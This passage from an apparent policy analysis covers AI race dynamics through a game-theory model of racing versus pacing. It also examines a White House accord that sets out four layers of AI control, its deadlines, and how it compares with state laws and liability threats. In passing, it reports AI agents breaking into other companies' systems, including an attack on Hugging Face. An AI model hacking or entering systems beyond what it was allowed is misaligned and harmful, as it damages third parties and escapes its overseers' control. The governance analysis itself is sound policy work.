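Developers can reply that a rule that benefits them may also prevent a disaster, just as strict safety rules may benefit an airline and save lives. Lawmakers can limit the harm to competition by exempting small companies, as California did by applying SB 53's main duties only to large developers. A developer that supports such an exemption is less likely to be seeking protection from competitors than one that wants every newcomer to meet the same requirements.

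### When two companies would slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, also between zero and one, which neither company controls. This speed represents the progress of safety research or the readiness of institutions.

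There is no danger while both companies' models stay within what safety measures can handle. Once the leading company passes that point, a disaster could happen at any moment, and the risk may grow the further past it the company goes. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the existing models remain too powerful until safety measures catch up.

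A company's profit grows as its own models improve (effect *a*) and shrinks as its rival's do (a smaller effect, *b*). If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of *a* − *b*. If both pace themselves, they advance exactly as fast as safety does, which is a fraction *g* of racing speed, and their profits grow at *g* × (*a* − *b*). Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*) × (*a* − *b*) to profit growth. If the risk of disaster is lower than this, each company does better by racing, and an agreement to pace can't last.

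Suppose one company leads and expects its rival to race whatever it does. If it slows to the speed of safety, it gives up (1 − *g*) × *a* in growth, because its progress slows while its rival's continues. If the risk exceeds this loss, the leader will slow down for a while anyway, so endless racing can't be an equilibrium. At risk levels in between, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

Suppose a year of racing adds 60 percentage points to the growth of a company's own profits and takes 40 points from its rival's, and that the yearly risk of disaster is the same at any distance above safety:

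| Speed of safety | Pacing can't last | Racing or pacing can last | Endless racing can't last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of full speed | Risk below 10% | 10% to 30% | Above 30% |
| 80% of full speed | Risk below 4% | 4% to 12% | Above 12% |

Faster safety progress favours pacing because companies give up less growth while waiting for it. Patience also favours pacing if the risk grows as companies get further in the race, because patient companies care more about the later dangers.

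Low risk always rules out permanent pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh can prove that the companies will race forever only if the companies also discount future profits heavily. In the example, the discount rate would have to exceed 250 per cent a year, far more than most businesses use. Low risk is therefore a better reason to expect pacing to fail than to expect the companies never to slow down.

In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slowed until its rival caught up and then resumed racing earned about 1.5 per cent less than one that never slowed. The companies also have to start early, because if models are already far ahead of safety, a pause would be long and dangerous, so the leader prefers to keep racing.

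Their version of pacing is also relevant to Ferguson's warning. The leader loses its advantage because it waits while the company behind it keeps racing. An agreement that froze every company in its current position would protect the leader much more.

#### Hidden progress

Companies can cheat because their internal AI systems may be well ahead of those they have released. In a further version of the model, each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay, so a cheat can build up a lead before its rival responds. With the values in the first row of the table, a discount rate of 30 per cent a year and a 12 per cent risk of disaster, pacing can last only if the delay is no longer than about six months. At a 20 per cent risk, it can last even with a delay of almost three years, because the race that follows discovery is more dangerous for the cheat as well.

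Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting a company's internal progress. This is a better reason to have them than their value as a signal of sincerity, because they would help even if every developer were insincere.

#### What a government could change

A government could finance safety research, require evaluators, or let companies discuss their pace without breaking competition law. It could also make companies liable for harm to the public. In the model, companies lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also bore some of society's losses. Where the companies could end up either racing or slowing down, a government might help just by bringing them together, since each needs only a good reason to expect the other to slow down.

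The model has only two companies, and both know how great the risk is. In reality, developers disagree about the risk, and a third company, perhaps in China, could keep racing while the other two slowed down. A government may also think the risk is high while the companies think it is too low to justify slowing down.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield approached the same problem more simply in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five factors that make a developer more likely to cooperate on safety:

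- *High trust.* It expects the others to cooperate.
- *Shared upside.* It gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- *Low exposure.* It loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- *Low advantage.* It gains little by cutting corners while the others cooperate.
- *Shared downside.* It does badly if nobody cooperates.

Suppose a developer gets a payoff of 60 if it and another developer both cooperate, 10 if only it cooperates, 50 if only it cuts corners and 20 if both do. It should cooperate if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will. If a regulator's protection raises the payoff from cooperating alone to 15, that threshold falls to 33 per cent. But if cutting corners alone is worth 70, the developer should never cooperate.

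This approach treats trust as something a developer brings to a single decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other and respond, so monitoring can replace some of the trust. The model also includes the speed of safety research, which none of the five factors covers directly.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new name for AI, with executives of six companies. They were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company undertook to have four layers of control:

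1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
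4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also doesn't define an independent auditor, require companies to publish audits, or specify what a board committee must do about a serious problem. A company could choose a friendly auditor, give it a narrow task and keep the result secret without breaking its promise.

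The companies gained the president's endorsement and the chance to write their own standards. Many already had internal safety teams, so the new burden is mainly the audits and the board committees. The government got a quick response to the break-ins without passing a law or recruiting its own inspectors. Trump argued that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. He had a fair point about expertise, though the government's own testers had examined Anthropic's safeguards in June.

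The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop its models, so the executives who wanted help to slow down did not get it. Trump does not share their fears of losing control of AI and says nobody can hold back its development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). Zuckerberg said the accord was only a start. By Segerson and Miceli's reasoning, companies can be expected to make a modest promise when a president opposes legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

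### The dates set on 3 December

Officials met representatives of the six companies on 3 December to agree on dates. (SpaceX represented xAI.) CNA and TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) describe the commitments, which differ in how much an outsider could check:

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could verify | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Whether the team exists and who leads it, if the company says so | Whether managers listen to it |
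| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | The auditor's name and other business with the company, if disclosed | What the auditor may see, and what it finds |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | The plan itself, and later any missed dates | Whether the controls work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls | How strict the standards are, if the companies publish them | Whether employees follow them |
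| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the committee has met, if the company says so | What it discussed and decided |

Announcing a plan is the easiest step to check, because it has to be done publicly. Hiring an auditor could matter more, but the auditors are due to start before anyone has agreed on what they should test. The companies said that standards for such audits still needed to be developed, and that they would coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association.

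The deadlines improve on the White House commitments of 2023, which had none. A company that has named no auditor by January will find it harder to claim progress. But all these commitments concern procedures, so a company could meet every deadline while its agents continued to break into other companies.

### How the accord compares with state law

State legislators have written some of the same ideas into law. Illinois's SB 315 is the closest match because it requires safety audits. According to Crowell & Moring, California also approved a process in October for validating AI auditors. The table compares the accord with these laws, the earlier laws of California and New York, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

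| Subject | White House accord | Laws and the federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Each company designs its own | California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Internal checks | A team reports problems to a board committee | California protects employees who report dangers |
| Outside audits | Voluntary, with no rules on who qualifies | Illinois makes audits compulsory; California will validate auditors |
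| Board oversight | An independent committee | The FRONTIER Act includes corporate governance, but Congress has not passed it |
| Reporting incidents | No duty to tell a government | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York from January 2027 |
| Breaking a promise | No legal penalty | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and for a first violation in New York |

The main advantage of a compulsory audit is that a company can't cancel it when it expects a bad result. Under the accord, developers with dangerous models have the most to gain from postponing their audits, which are the ones governments most need. The incident clauses matter too, because a company could comply fully with the accord and still delay telling a government about a break-in, as OpenAI did with Australia.

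But a law doesn't guarantee caution. If releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million to a company, a $1 million fine won't stop it, though harm to its reputation and the risk of lawsuits might. The accord also covers six leading developers at once, wherever they are based, whereas a state may face a challenge from the federal task force that Trump created to fight state AI laws.

Congress might use the clause about future legislation to make the accord binding, or it might pass a weak version that overrides stricter state laws. In that case, the companies would have a uniform national rule, and Illinois could lose its compulsory audits.

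### Threats that might back the accord

The FTC has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, not compliance with the accord. But US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so the FTC could take action against a company that announced an independent audit and had not carried one out. This would make a public promise closer to a tied-hands signal. The companies can reduce the risk by saying little about what their audits cover.

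This threat has some force even though Ferguson is suspicious of new regulation, because he and Trump have both said that the government will strictly enforce existing laws against bad conduct. However, after signing the accord, Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. A company might reasonably wonder how far the president would support an investigation of executives he had just praised for policing themselves.

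In October, Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had made the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Part of its task is to consider whether AI companies can be held responsible for wrongdoing under existing liability laws. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the accord's last deadline.

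That timing gives companies a reason to have something to show by the end of January. The officials could recommend stricter enforcement if a company had missed its dates, though their instructions don't require them to check. The officials also have to keep the United States ahead in AI, so companies may expect them to overlook a delay that did no visible harm.

Private lawsuits don't depend on the administration's priorities. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company. The prospect of damages should make developers more careful, but it could also weaken the audits. A written report of an unsolved problem may help future plaintiffs, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep the auditor's questions narrow.
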